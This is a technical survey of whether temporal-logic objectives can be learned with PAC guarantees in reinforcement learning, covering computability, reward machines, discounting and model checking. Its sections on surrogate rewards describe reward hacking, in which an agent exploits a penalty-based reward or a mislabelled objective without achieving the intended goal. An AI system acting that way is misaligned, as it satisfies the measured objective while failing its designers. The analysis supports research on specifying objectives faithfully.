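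The published listing sets n to ⌈log₂ ε⌉, which has the wrong sign. For ε = 0.1, this gives n = −3, which allows an error of 2³ = 8. The discounted-sum program reaches that accuracy after reading three rewards, so the search returns H = 3, although trajectories that share three steps can differ in score by more than 7. Correcting only the sign gives n = ⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉ = 4, which is still too small because two scores that are each within 1/16 of q₄ can differ by 0.125, which exceeds ε. Using n = ⌈log₂(2/ε)⌉ = 5 accounts for the error in both scores, and the search then returns H = 55.

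H = 55 is safe, but the formula for the tail shows that 44 steps are enough for ε = 0.1. The search finds how far one particular program reads, so a program that reads less for the same objective could give a smaller H. The search is also extremely slow. With 10 states and 4 actions, confirming H = 55 means running the program on 40⁵⁵ (about 10⁸⁸) prefixes. Calculating H directly is better when possible, but the search works for every computable objective, including those with no known formula.

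### The theorem and its algorithm

When computation counts as well as samples, C(1/ε, 1/δ, |S|, |A|) bounds the total number of steps the learner's program takes. Yang and colleagues proved in 2023 that every computable objective is PAC-learnable in this stricter sense. Their learner combines the search with the reduction to H steps. With the accuracies set correctly, it sets n = ⌈log₂(4/ε)⌉, so that 2⁻ⁿ is at most ε/4, and searches for an H at which the objective's program can always return qₙ. It then runs the reduction as before, except that the reward at step H is the program's output qₙ for the recorded history, and it uses ORLC with accuracy ε/2.

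The reward differs from the true score by at most ε/4 on every trajectory. This error can arise for both the learned policy and the best one, and ORLC adds ε/2, so the learned policy is within ε of optimal. When the objective is discounted reward with a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, n is 6 and H is 62.

The program's answer depends only on the H steps it has read, so this version does not have to complete a history with an imaginary future. The published proof for continuous objectives loses accuracy at that step. When the published listing scores a history, it mistakenly passes the program an accuracy instead of the whole number n.

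Two details need care to make every step computable. First, ORLC requires rewards within a known range, which the learner can find by running the objective's program on all prefixes of length H. Second, ORLC compares upper estimates that contain logarithms and square roots, and no program can reliably compare two arbitrary real numbers. The learner should therefore round the estimates up to nearby rational numbers and compare those. The rounded values are still valid upper estimates, and if the rounding is fine enough, it has a negligible effect on the guarantee.

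Once the search has returned H, the learner can use the published bound for ORLC to compute in advance how many episodes it needs.

These results do not make the learner practical, since the theorem treats the objective as fixed and does not describe how the resources needed grow from one objective to another. Yang's thesis leaves that question to future work. Yang notes that answering it would first require fixing a language for writing objectives, because the same objective may be short in one language and long in another.

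### Continuous but not computable

The following objective is continuous, but no program computes it. We number all computer programs that take no input 1, 2, 3, and so on, and set the weight cᵢ to 2⁻ⁱ if program i eventually halts and to −2⁻ⁱ if it runs forever. A robot moves between rooms, some of them labelled *a*. Its score is the sum of cᵢ over all i for which it is in a room labelled *a* after its i-th move.

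This objective is uniformly continuous because everything after move H changes the score by at most 2⁻ᴴ, so it is PAC-learnable if the learner can query an oracle for scores. H is also easy to compute, since ⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉ moves are enough.

However, no program can compute the scores. On a trajectory where the robot visits *a* only after move i, the score is either 2⁻ⁱ or −2⁻ⁱ, depending on whether program i halts. An approximation to within 2⁻ⁱ⁻¹ has the same sign as the true score, so a program that computed the scores could also decide whether any given program halts. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

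No learning program can meet the PAC guarantee for this objective, even if it looks for good policies without computing scores. Consider a world with two rooms, one labelled *a* and one not, in which the robot always reaches the room it chooses. The best policy is to be in *a* after move i exactly when program i halts. Suppose a learning program met the PAC guarantee, and set ε = 2⁻ⁱ/4. A wrong choice on move i lowers the score by 2⁻ⁱ, so an ε-optimal policy chooses wrongly there at most a quarter of the time. Because the world contains no randomness, another program could simulate all the learner's samples, run the learner, and check which room its policy is more likely to choose on move i. This would again solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

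For any single ε, only the first H weights matter, and some program has the right H weights built in. But no one program can produce good policies for every ε.

Computability is sufficient for learning by program, but not necessary. Yang gives the example of a computable objective plus Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly generated program halts. No program can guarantee an approximation of this number to every requested accuracy, so the sum is uncomputable. But the constant adds the same amount to every policy's value, so a learner can ignore it and still find a near-optimal policy.

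### Computability elsewhere in learning theory

Other researchers have combined learning with computability for learners that receive independent random examples and do not act in an environment. Their results sound similar to the ones above, but "undecidable" can mean either that the accepted axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute a statement, or that no program correctly answers every question in a family of yes-or-no questions.

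Ben-David, Hrubeš, Moran and colleagues (2019) use the first meaning in *Learnability can be undecidable*. An unknown distribution puts all its probability on finitely many points between 0 and 1. The learner sees a fixed number of random draws and has to name a finite set of points that contains at least two thirds of the probability. They proved that a learner can do this reliably exactly when there are only finitely many infinite sizes between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) do not settle whether this condition holds, so they do not settle whether such a learner exists.

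Their learner can be any mathematical function, computable or not, and they attribute the undecidability to this. The negative result for F *a*, by contrast, is an ordinary theorem about what a program can do, and its proof is short.

*On Learnability with Computable Learners* (Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) requires both the learner and the classifier it returns to be programs. A classifier answers yes or no on every whole number, and the learner should do nearly as well as the best classifier in a given class. Without the requirement that both be programs, a class is PAC-learnable exactly when it has finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit to how many inputs the class can label in every possible way. Some classes with finite VC dimension are not PAC-learnable under this requirement.

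The counterexample also uses the halting problem. The i-th classifier in the class answers yes on 2i, on 2i + 1 if program i halts when given its own number as input, and no on everything else. Each classifier is trivial to program, but no program can learn the class if it must return a classifier from the class. Learning becomes easy if the learner may return other classifiers, because it can then choose from all classifiers that answer yes on at most two inputs.

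In a 2021 follow-up, Agarwal and colleagues asked whether there is a class of finite VC dimension that no program can learn, even with this extra freedom. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, proved that such a class exists by constructing one of VC dimension 1. The s-th classifier in that class labels x positive if program x halts within s steps when given its own number as input.

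Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Find a witness or shatter*, then found the exact condition for a program to be able to learn a class when it may return any classifier. For some k, a program must be able to take any k + 1 inputs and find a labelling of them that no classifier in the class produces. Finite VC dimension guarantees that such a labelling exists, but not that a program can find it. In much the same way, uniform continuity guarantees that a suitable H and a score for every history exist, and computability lets a program find them.

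Every computable objective in reinforcement learning has a computable bound on the number of samples needed to learn it, but Delle Rose and colleagues constructed a class in PAC learning that has no such bound, even though programs can learn it while returning only its members. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (2024) describes learning by program as a middle ground between counting samples alone and requiring polynomial running time. The theorem on computable objectives occupies the same middle ground in reinforcement learning.

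### Can a program decide what is learnable?

A program can decide whether an LTL formula is learnable, because the automaton test decides whether the formula is finitary. This is usually impossible for classes of classifiers. Sterkenburg shows that if some of the classes that programs can list from a given stock of classifiers are learnable and others are not, no program can tell which are learnable, under any notion of learnability. *On statistical learning of graphs* (2025) shows that the problem is Σ⁰₂-complete for classes that come from computable graphs, so even a device that solved the halting problem could not decide every case.

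When designers may specify objectives by programs instead of formulas, learnability becomes undecidable, as it is for classifiers. For any program e, one such objective is "*a* occurs before e halts". If e halts after T steps, the first T steps of a trajectory determine whether it satisfies the objective, so the objective is finitary and learnable. If e never halts, the objective is the same as F *a*, which is not learnable. A program that could decide whether such objectives are learnable would therefore solve the halting problem.

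The other kind of undecidability follows from the same objective. Let e search through all proofs in ZFC and halt if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, e never halts and the objective is not learnable. But ZFC cannot then prove that the objective is not learnable, because such a proof would also prove ZFC's consistency, contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Sterkenburg describes a similar construction by Caro for classifiers. A designer who writes objectives as programs therefore has no general test for learnability, and has to prove for each objective that its program always answers with the required accuracy.

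## Turning a formula into a reward function

A designer who cannot get a guarantee for F *goal* can instead have the program optimise a learnable surrogate objective, usually a discounted reward, and hope that policies which do well on it also satisfy the formula. The guarantee then applies to the surrogate, so its usefulness depends on how closely the surrogate matches the formula, and simple surrogates can match it very poorly.

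### A penalty for stepping on water

For "reach the goal and never step on water", the obvious reward is a positive number at the goal and a negative number for every step on water. Yang worked out the probability that the policy maximising this reward satisfies the formula on a slippery grid. If the penalty is small, the robot crosses the water because that route is faster. The robot never leaves the start tile if the penalty is large, since staying still is the safest way to avoid water. The probability is close to 0 at both extremes and peaks for penalties between about 0.5 and 4. This range also shifts when the discount factor changes from 0.8 to 0.9. Yang presents this as a case of reward hacking, in which a program exploits the reward without achieving the true objective.

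The right penalty also depends on the environment. On the six tiles, suppose the robot gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses c for each step on water, with a discount of 0.9. If moves fail with probability 0.1, crossing is worth more than staying put as long as c is below about 8.9. If they fail with probability 0.3, that limit drops to about 2.2. With a penalty of 5, the robot therefore crosses in the first case and satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, the highest possible. In the second case it stays on the start tile and satisfies the formula with probability 0, although 0.7 was possible.

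Sometimes no penalty on bad states will make a robot choose the route most likely to satisfy the formula. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot with two routes to a goal. The first always passes through a bad state for one step. The second avoids bad states with probability 1 − p, but otherwise traps the robot in one forever. The task is ¬*bad* U *goal*, so the first route satisfies it with probability 0 and the second with probability 1 − p. With a discount of 0.8 and a reward of 1 for the goal, any penalty above 0.16 makes the robot choose the second route when p is 0.1, but no penalty does when p is 0.3.

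This happens because a reward counts discounted visits to bad states. The first route has one visit, which counts 0.8. The second has infinitely many if the robot gets trapped, which count 4p on average, or 1.2 when p is 0.3. In that case, raising the penalty makes the second route look even worse.

### Rewards with memory

Checking the formula in this example only requires remembering whether the robot has visited a bad state before the goal. A reward machine provides this memory. Yang and colleagues take the definition from a 2019 paper by Camacho and colleagues. The machine has a finite set of states U, a start state u₀, a function that picks the next machine state from the current one and the latest labels, and a function that assigns a reward r(u, u′) to each move from u to u′. A trajectory's score is the discounted sum of these rewards.

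For ¬*bad* U *goal*, three machine states are enough: *searching*, *arrived* and *failed*. The machine gives a reward of 1 when it moves from *searching* to *arrived*, and 0 otherwise. The first route now yields 0 and the second yields 0.64(1 − p), so the robot chooses the second route for every p below 1.

A single reward on arrival is not enough for F *goal* ∧ G ¬*water*, because the robot might get wet afterwards. The machine can give a reward of 1 − γ for every step it spends in *arrived*. A robot that reaches the goal at step n and stays dry then receives γⁿ in total. One that gets wet at a later step m receives γⁿ − γᵐ, which is close to 0 if γ is close enough to 1.

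### Paying for a task that never ends

A formula such as G F *check* has no moment of success at which to give a reward. Rewarding each visit to a marked state of its Büchi automaton, which seems the natural alternative, can favor the wrong policy because it encourages frequent visits, while the formula requires only that visits never stop. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that surely makes an accepting move every ten steps with one that, with probability ½, makes an accepting move at every step and otherwise never makes one. The first is more likely to satisfy the formula, but the second has the higher expected reward.

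A 2014 method by Sadigh and colleagues has this fault and another one. According to Hahn and colleagues, it was the first to apply model-free learning, which does not estimate transition probabilities, to this problem. The method uses a deterministic Rabin automaton and creates a separate reward function for each of the automaton's pairs, with positive reward for the pair's good set of states and negative reward for its bad set. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, with suitable settings, maximising the reward gives such a policy.

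Hahn and colleagues refute this with an example of four cells in a square. From the start cell, the action *go* moves the robot to one of the two neighbouring cells at random, and the action *rest* keeps it where it is. One neighbour is labelled *g0* and the other *g1*. To satisfy the formula, the robot must eventually stay forever in *g0* or forever in *g1*, and it must never enter the opposite corner. Moving once and then resting succeeds with probability 1. But each Rabin pair covers only one of the two labels. If the robot is rewarded only for *g0* and lands in *g1*, it moves again and enters the forbidden corner with probability ½. When both neighbours are equally likely, it satisfies the formula with probability 2/3. Rewarding only *g1* causes the same problem.

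Later work mostly uses Büchi automata. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) also reports that using Rabin automata fails, but adds that converting a deterministic Rabin automaton into a suitable Büchi automaton is no longer hard.

Hahn and colleagues use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and add a sink to its product with the environment. Each accepting transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues normally. The program maximises the probability of reaching the sink. A run with only k accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is small when ζ is close to 1, while a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1, however far apart they are.

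Bozkurt and colleagues get a similar effect with two discount factors. Let B be the set of accepting states in the product. The reward and discount at state s are

R(s) = 1 − γ_B and Γ(s) = γ_B if s is in B,
R(s) = 0 and Γ(s) = γ otherwise.

Each reward is multiplied by the discounts of all earlier states. A trajectory with b accepting visits scores at most 1 − γ_Bᵇ. The factor γ must be much closer to 1 than γ_B is, so that the time between visits lowers the score only slightly. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, the two policies from the frequency example score as follows.

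| Score | Accepts every tenth step, surely | Accepts every step with probability ½, otherwise never |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0.01 per visit, one discount of 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Bozkurt and colleagues' two discounts | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Hahn and colleagues' sink, any ζ below 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Satisfaction probability | 1 | 0.50 |

Hahn and colleagues tested their method on 21 models with between 3 and 122 states, and confirmed the learned probabilities using a model checker with full access to each model. One model, which offers a choice between two chains of states, shows how hard ζ can be to set. The first chain has many accepting transitions but ends where no more are possible, and the second has none until it reaches an accepting end component. In theory the second chain is better for every ζ, since it leads to the sink with probability 1. But if the first chain has 20 accepting transitions,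 it leads there with probability 0.88 at ζ = 0.9. After 20,000 episodes with a small ζ, Q-learning assigned the two chains equal values and mixed them, for a satisfaction probability of 0.5. Its estimate for the first chain reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

### What is learnable at fixed settings

For fixed discounts, both reward machines and Bozkurt and colleagues' objective are computable, so Yang and colleagues' 2023 theorem implies that they are PAC-learnable. In the two-discount scheme, the reward remaining after H steps is at most γ^H, where γ is the larger discount. With γ = 0.9999, a horizon of 23,025 steps is enough to bring this bound below ε = 0.1. The program that evaluates the score must also try every resolution of the automaton's nondeterministic choices and keep the highest score.

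Yang and colleagues say that the same strategy applies to Hahn and colleagues' scheme, but it does so only if the program also discounts the reward for reaching the sink. Without a discount, a trajectory scores 1 for F *goal* if it reaches the goal and 0 if it never does, whatever ζ is. The surrogate is then identical to F *goal*, so it is not PAC-learnable.

### Waiting or gambling

Objectives with fixed discounts are learnable, but they can favor a policy that is less likely to satisfy the original formula. Suppose a robot can wait by a door that opens onto the goal with probability p at each step, or take a gamble that puts it at the goal in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise makes the goal permanently unreachable. Waiting satisfies F *goal* with probability 1 for every positive p, while gambling satisfies it with probability 0.5.

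Now score a trajectory γⁿ if it first reaches the goal at step n. The expected scores are

waiting: pγ / (1 − γ(1 − p)), gambling: γ/2.

Waiting scores higher exactly when 1 − γ is below p/(1 − p). With p = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, waiting scores 0.09 and gambling scores 0.495. A PAC algorithm run on this surrogate with ε = 0.1 will therefore return the gambling policy with high probability. That policy satisfies the PAC guarantee for the surrogate, but the robot misses the goal about half the time when it could have reached it every time by waiting. Bozkurt and colleagues' objective has the same problem, because its score for F *goal* is also γⁿ, where γ is the discount outside accepting states.

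| p | Waiting wins if γ is above | Horizon at that γ, for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.889 | 20 steps |
| 0.001 | 0.998999 | 2,300 steps |
| 0.000001 | About 0.999999 | About 2.3 million steps |

A designer who does not know p cannot tell which row applies. Setting γ extremely close to 1 covers more environments, but any γ the designer picks is still wrong for some smaller p. The horizon also grows roughly like 1/p, as the lower bound for the lever hall did.

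Hahn and colleagues' sink handles the waiting example correctly if the reward is undiscounted, but it can fail in the reverse case. Suppose a robot stands on a perch that collapses with probability p at each step. It can stay, or jump and land on solid ground with probability 0.5. The formula is G ¬*fallen*. Staying satisfies it with probability 0, since the perch eventually collapses, while jumping satisfies it with probability 0.5. But with p = 0.001 and ζ = 0.99, staying leads to the sink with probability 0.91 and jumping with probability 0.505. The program chooses correctly exactly when 1 − ζ is below p/(1 − p), the same threshold as before.

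Alur and colleagues (2021) point out that, in both methods, a large enough ζ or γ preserves optimality for each environment and formula, but how large depends on the unknown transition probabilities. In practice, users of the sink method set ζ to a large default value and hope that it is enough.

### Translations to discounted and average reward

A cleverer discounted reward does not avoid this problem in general. Alur and colleagues define an optimality-preserving translation as a program that receives the formula, states, actions, initial state and labelling, but not the transition probabilities, and returns a new objective. Whatever the probabilities are, every policy that is optimal for the new objective must also be optimal for the formula. They proved that no such translation exists from reachability to discounted reward, even if the discount factor may depend on the inputs and the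 rewards on the whole history.

The proof uses a robot with two actions. The first leads to the goal with probability p₁, and otherwise to a dead end. The second leads to a waiting room, from which the robot moves to the goal with probability q at each step.

1. Set p₁ = 1 and q = 0. Only the first action reaches the goal, so the surrogate must score it higher, by some margin.
2. Because of the discount, there is a time t after which the remaining rewards add up to less than half this margin.
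3. Make q positive, but so small that the robot almost certainly stays in the waiting room for t steps. The second action's score hardly changes.
4. Lower p₁ slightly below 1. The first action's score hardly changes either, so the surrogate still prefers it.

But the second action, unlike the first, now reaches the goal with probability 1. With small changes, the same argument works for safety formulas.

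This theorem does not cover every scheme, because adding a sink or an automaton changes the environment as well as the objective. Alur and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, about near-optimal policies. It covers translations that may change the environment, provided that each step in the new environment uses at most one step in the original and that the new objective is robust to small errors in the model, as discounted reward is. Such a translation cannot ensure, even for safety formulas, that policies close enough to optimal for the new objective are close to optimal for the formula. "Close enough" may depend on the transition probabilities, so the result does not simply follow from the absence of a PAC algorithm.

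Average reward avoids the problem because it weights all steps equally. For F *goal*, a machine can give a reward of 1 at every step after the robot has reached the goal. The long-run average is 1 if the robot ever reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. For every positive p, waiting therefore has an expected average of 1, and gambling has 0.5. Alur and colleagues showed that such machines exist for all reachability and safety formulas.

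They also showed that G F *b* is harder. A machine that reads only labels must give a higher average reward for constant *b* than for no *b*. If *b* occurs once in a million steps, the average reward is almost the same as for no *b*. The average reward is therefore higher for a 99 per cent chance of constant *b* than for the certainty of *b* once in a million steps. It was an open problem whether a machine that also reads states and actions could do better.

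Le and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* by constructing an optimality-preserving translation to average reward for every LTL formula, and more generally for every condition that a deterministic Rabin automaton can check. The translation needs a reward machine because rewards without memory are not enough. Suppose a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once, and then drives in a loop forever. Without memory, its long-run average reward depends only on the loop, so a car that never visits the station can earn the same average by driving in the same loop.

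Le and colleagues' construction is easiest to see when the possible transitions are known. They select small accepting end components in which the robot has only one action per state. A robot that commits to one of these cannot avoid its accepting states, so the machine can safely give a reward of 1 per step, however rarely those states occur. Rewarding every step inside an arbitrary accepting end component would not work, because the robot might stay in a part of it that has no accepting states. Their full theorem does not require the learner to know which transitions are possible.

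The translation does not make the formula PAC-learnable, because average reward jumps in the same way when p falls to 0 and is not PAC-learnable either. Le and colleagues achieve learning in the limit by solving a sequence of discounted problems.

### What recent methods promise

Recent papers continue several of these approaches. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) translates formulas into limit-deterministic Büchi automata, on the grounds that Rabin automata and general Büchi automata cause difficulties in reinforcement learning. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) combines average reward with "good-for-MDP" Büchi automata, whose nondeterministic choices a policy can resolve without reducing the probability of satisfying the formula. Both kinds of automaton represent the formula exactly,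 so the choice of automaton cannot provide a finite-sample guarantee for an infinite-horizon formula. A method that optimises the formula itself must still make assumptions about the environment or guarantee only convergence in the limit.

Palasamudram and colleagues learn reachability directly, without rewards. They prove that, with probability 1, their algorithm returns only optimal policies from some finite stage onward, but the user does not know which stage. They object that Le and colleagues' method relies on discount factors unrelated to the structure of the environment and has no implementation. Asadi and colleagues do give a finite bound, but it depends on the average length of a successful run.

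### Logics with the discount built in

A designer can give the temporal operators a learnable meaning from the start instead of approximating a formula with a reward. Littman and colleagues did this in 2017 with geometric LTL, in which each operator has a probability θ of expiring at every step. F_θ *a* requires *a* to occur before the operator expires, and G_θ *a* requires *a* to hold until then. A trajectory's score is the probability, over the random expiry times, that it satisfies the formula. If *a* first occurs at step n, F_θ *a* scores (1 − θ)ⁿ. If *a* first fails at step n, G_θ *a* scores 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

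Unlike a fixed deadline, random expiry does not require the automaton to count steps. It also makes the score less sensitive to small errors. If the perch's chance of collapsing rises from 0 to 0.001 per step, the probability that staying put satisfies G ¬*fallen* drops from 1 to 0, but with θ = 0.1 the geometric score drops only to 0.99.

Yang and colleagues proved that geometric LTL is PAC-learnable. Once all operators in a formula expire at the same step, later steps no longer affect the result. With expiry probabilities θ₁, θ₂ and so on, this happens at each step with probability θ₁θ₂…, so a sufficient horizon is

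H = log ε / log(1 − θ₁θ₂…).

With θ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, H is 22 for one operator. The chance that two operators both expire in the same step is only 0.01, so H rises to 230 for two. With θ = 0.01, H is 230 for one operator and 23,025 for two. This bound is often larger than necessary. For F_θ *a* ∧ G_θ *b*, it is enough that each operator has expired at some point, which takes only 29 steps with θ = 0.1.

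*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) criticises geometric LTL because the meaning of nested operators is unclear. Yang and colleagues' version makes that meaning precise by giving each operator one stream of expiry events, which applies wherever in the trajectory the program evaluates the operator. Alur and colleagues study a different logic without random expiry, which Almagor, Boker and Kupferman had introduced for model checking. Each temporal operator has a discount λ below 1. F_λ *a* scores λⁿ if *a* first occurs at step n, and G_λ *a* scores 1 − λⁿ if *a* first fails at step n. Negation turns a score x into 1 − x, "or" takes the higher of two scores, and "and" takes the lower.

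Under these discounted rules, a trajectory can earn a positive score on a formula that no trajectory satisfies, such as G *a* ∧ F ¬*a*, which requires *a* both to always hold and to fail at some point. A trajectory on which *a* first fails at step k scores the lower of λᵏ and 1 − λᵏ. With λ = 0.99, the best policy keeps *a* true for 69 steps and then makes it false, for a score of almost ½. It has to count those steps, so it needs more memory as λ approaches 1. If different operators have different discounts, the best policy may need infinite memory. If they all share one discount, Alur and colleagues can translate the formula exactly into a finite reward machine.

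They also prove that every discounted formula is PAC-learnable. For formulas with several discounts, computing an exactly optimal policy in a known environment was still an open problem when they wrote. This is compatible with PAC-learnability because a PAC learner only has to come close to the optimum.

Neither logic solves the waiting problem. F_λ *goal* scores λⁿ, so with λ = 0.99 the robot still gambles. For F G *up* with the same λ, a pendulum that stays up for the first 500 steps and then falls for good scores 0.993. One that takes 100 steps to swing up and then balances forever scores only 0.37, although it is the only one of the two that satisfies the original formula. These scores are acceptable if the designer values promptness at this rate. But if the designer chose the discount only to make learning possible, the discounted formula is again a surrogate for the intended objective.

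### When the formula is not what the designer meant

Yang argues that reward hacking arises because the reward is a surrogate for the true objective. If a designer could state that objective directly, and a program could learn it with a guarantee, the program's behaviour would be predictably optimal. Yang presents the thesis's results as a step towards agents that align with formally defined objectives.

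The thesis's opening example, F *goal* ∧ G ¬*water*, states the objective directly, but no finite-sample guarantee exists for it. Adding a deadline of 15 steps makes such a guarantee possible but changes the objective. The designer still has to choose between the intended formula and a learnable one, although a deadline is easier to understand than a water penalty.

Even for a finitary formula, the theorems take the formula and the labelling as given. A robot that knocks over a lamp on its way to the goal satisfies F *goal* ∧ G ¬*water*, because the formula does not mention lamps. The labelling can also be wrong. If somebody forgets to label the water tile in the six-tile example, the policy that goes down to the ledge, through the water to the shore and up to the goal has satisfaction probability 1 according to the labels, although the true probability is 0. The crossing policy can do no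 better than 1, so the learner may return either policy. The PAC guarantee covers all labellings, including wrong ones, so it does not help detect the error. I think this is the main limit on the thesis's claim about alignment, because a formula removes the need to tune numbers, but somebody still has to check that its propositions correspond to the right things in the world.

### Learning the formula from demonstrations

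One response is to infer the formula from examples of good and bad behaviour, the task that Neider and Roy survey. But finite demonstrations cannot show whether the objective has a deadline. If *a* occurs within 40 steps in every demonstration, the examples fit F *a*, "*a* within 40 steps" and "*a* within a million steps" equally well. A demonstration in which *a* occurs later can rule out the shorter deadlines, but never all of them. Bad examples do not help either, because no finite recording violates F *a*, and labelling a 40-step recording without *a* as a failure already assumes a deadline.

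This ambiguity matters because "*a* within 40 steps" is PAC-learnable and F *a* is not. A program that searches for the smallest formula consistent with the examples will return F *a*, since the version with a deadline needs dozens of X operators. The designer therefore has to supply either the deadline or examples that describe an infinite future, such as an opening followed by a loop that repeats forever.

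A related problem arises when the reward machine is unknown. In a regular decision process, what happens next depends on the history through a finite automaton that the learner cannot see. Yang and colleagues list *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) among the earlier PAC results for particular objectives. The learner cannot use the product construction at the start, because it must first infer from samples which histories lead to the same automaton state.

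## What knowledge of the environment restores a finite guarantee

A designer who wants to keep the formula unchanged can supply information about the environment instead. In the lever hall, no number of samples is large enough because the exit probability can be arbitrarily small. A lower bound on the minimum transition probability, p_min, limits how rare an exit can be. For example, if every possible transition has probability at least 0.01, trying an action 299 times reveals any given successor with probability at least 0.95, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05.

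Finding every transition takes more tries. The six-tile world has 30 tile-action pairs. If every successor has probability at least 0.01, each pair has at most 100 successors, so there are at most 3,000 transitions. With 1,095 tries per pair, or 32,850 in total, the chance of missing any transition is below 0.05. In a world without randomness, p_min is 1 and one try per pair is enough.

### From the transition graph to a policy

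A learner that has found every transition can compute the set of product states from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, because that set does not depend on the exact transition probabilities. The best probability of satisfying the formula equals the best probability of reaching this set, so the remaining problem is reachability. For G F *check*, the set contains every state from which some policy makes the robot return to a health check infinitely often with probability 1.

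The learner still has to estimate the probability of reaching the set. In the earlier example with *win* and *lose*, errors below 0.001 ruined such an estimate, but those errors were 90 per cent of the true transition probabilities.

Small relative errors do much less harm. Under a policy that depends only on the current product state, the probability of reaching the set is a ratio of two sums. Each term in the sums is a product of transition probabilities, at most one per state, and no term is subtracted. If every estimate is within a fraction η of the true value, the ratio changes by at most a factor of ((1 + η)/(1 − η))ⁿ, where n is the number of product states. From p_min, the learner can calculate how many tries make η small enough. With a generative model, the number of samples it needs is polynomial in the size of the product, 1/ε, 1/p_min and ln(1/δ).

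A learner that can only act and reset may need far more samples. Suppose a robot has to pass 20 doors in a row, and each attempt opens the next door with probability ½ and otherwise sends the robot back to the start. Here p_min is ½, but the robot needs about 2.1 million attempts on average to pass all 20 doors. For such a learner, knowing p_min makes the required number of samples finite but not polynomial in the number of states.

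### How end components stall value iteration

Model checkers usually compute reachability probabilities by value iteration. Each state's estimate starts at 1 for the target and 0 elsewhere. In every round, the program averages the successors' estimates for each action, weighted by their probabilities, and gives the state the highest average. The estimates rise towards the true probabilities, but the procedure doesn't show how close they are. Until about a decade ago, popular model checkers could therefore stop far from the true result, as Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues recount in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024).

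Bounded value iteration adds an upper estimate, which starts at 1 and follows the same update rule. The program can stop once the two estimates for the initial state are within ε of each other. However, the upper estimate may never come down because of end components, which are sets of states and actions within which a policy can remain forever.

On the six tiles, the middle tile and the action of staying put form an end component. For the formula F *goal* ∧ G ¬*water*, the upper estimate starts at 0 once the robot is wet and at 1 elsewhere. Moving right from the middle tile has an upper estimate of 0.9, but staying put has the middle tile's own upper estimate, which is 1. The maximum over the actions is therefore 1 in every round. The start tile's lower estimate rises towards 0.9 while its upper estimate remains at 1, so the program never stops.

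A robot that stays in this end component forever never reaches the goal. To fix this, the program lowers the upper estimate of every end component without a target to that of the best action that can lead out. On the middle tile, this gives 0.9. The start and ledge tiles form another end component, whose best exit is to move right from the start. Its upper estimate is first 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91, then 0.901, and it approaches the true value of 0.9.

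Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, 2014) and, independently, Haddad and Monmege identified end components as the only obstacle and showed how to handle them in any MDP.

### Upper and lower estimates from samples

All of this requires the exact transition probabilities. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, adapted bounded value iteration to a learner that has only samples and a lower bound on p_min. For each transition, the learner computes a cautious estimate

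P̂(s, a, s′) = max(0, f − c), with c = √( ln(1/δ_T) / (2n) ).

Here n is the number of times it has tried action a in state s, f is the fraction of those tries that led to s′, and δ_T is the failure probability allowed for a single transition. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability is at least P̂ with probability at least 1 − δ_T.

The cautious estimates for one action add up to less than 1, leaving some probability unassigned. The lower estimate of the action's value counts this remainder as certain failure, and the upper estimate counts it as certain success. Suppose an action leads to the target or to a dead end with probability ½ each, and in five tries the learner reaches the target once and the dead end four times. With δ_T = 0.1, c is about 0.48, so P̂ is 0 for the target and 0.32 for the dead end. The action's value lies between 0 and 0.68. After 500 tries with an even split,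 the interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

The learner also has to decide whether a set of states that looks like an end component really is one. For this it uses the test for rare exits that Daca and colleagues had applied to fixed policies, and waits until it has tried each action at least

ln(δ_T) / ln(1 − p_min)

times. To keep the total failure probability below δ, the learner divides δ among all the transitions that could exist, of which there are at most 1/p_min for each explored pair of a state and an action. For 30 pairs and δ = 0.1, the test requires 76 tries per action if p_min is 0.1, and 12,606 if it is 0.001.

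The full algorithm alternates between simulating trajectories, guided by the current upper estimates, and running bounded value iteration from scratch on the transitions it has counted. Each round is allowed half the failure probability of the previous one, so the total stays below δ however many rounds there are.

### Stopping before the interval is narrow

A user can stop this algorithm at any time and get an interval that contains the best reachability probability with confidence 1 − δ, but the interval's width may still be 1. Ashok and colleagues prove that, for any chosen ε, some schedule of simulations makes the interval narrower than ε, though the worst-case schedule is far too long to run.

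They tested the algorithm on 16 problems, giving each run 30 minutes on one processor core. They also tested a version in which the learner knows how many successors each action has. That learner can keep trying an action until it has seen every successor, so it needs no statistical test for exits. The table shows five of the problems. Its last column gives the number of steps that the 2014 algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues must take before it changes its first estimate.

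| Problem | States | Width of interval with p_min only | Width with number of successors as well | Steps before first change in the 2014 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 272 | 0.171 | 0.009 | 10³³⁸ |
| pacman | 498 | 0.009 | 0.0006 | 10¹⁸⁰¹ |
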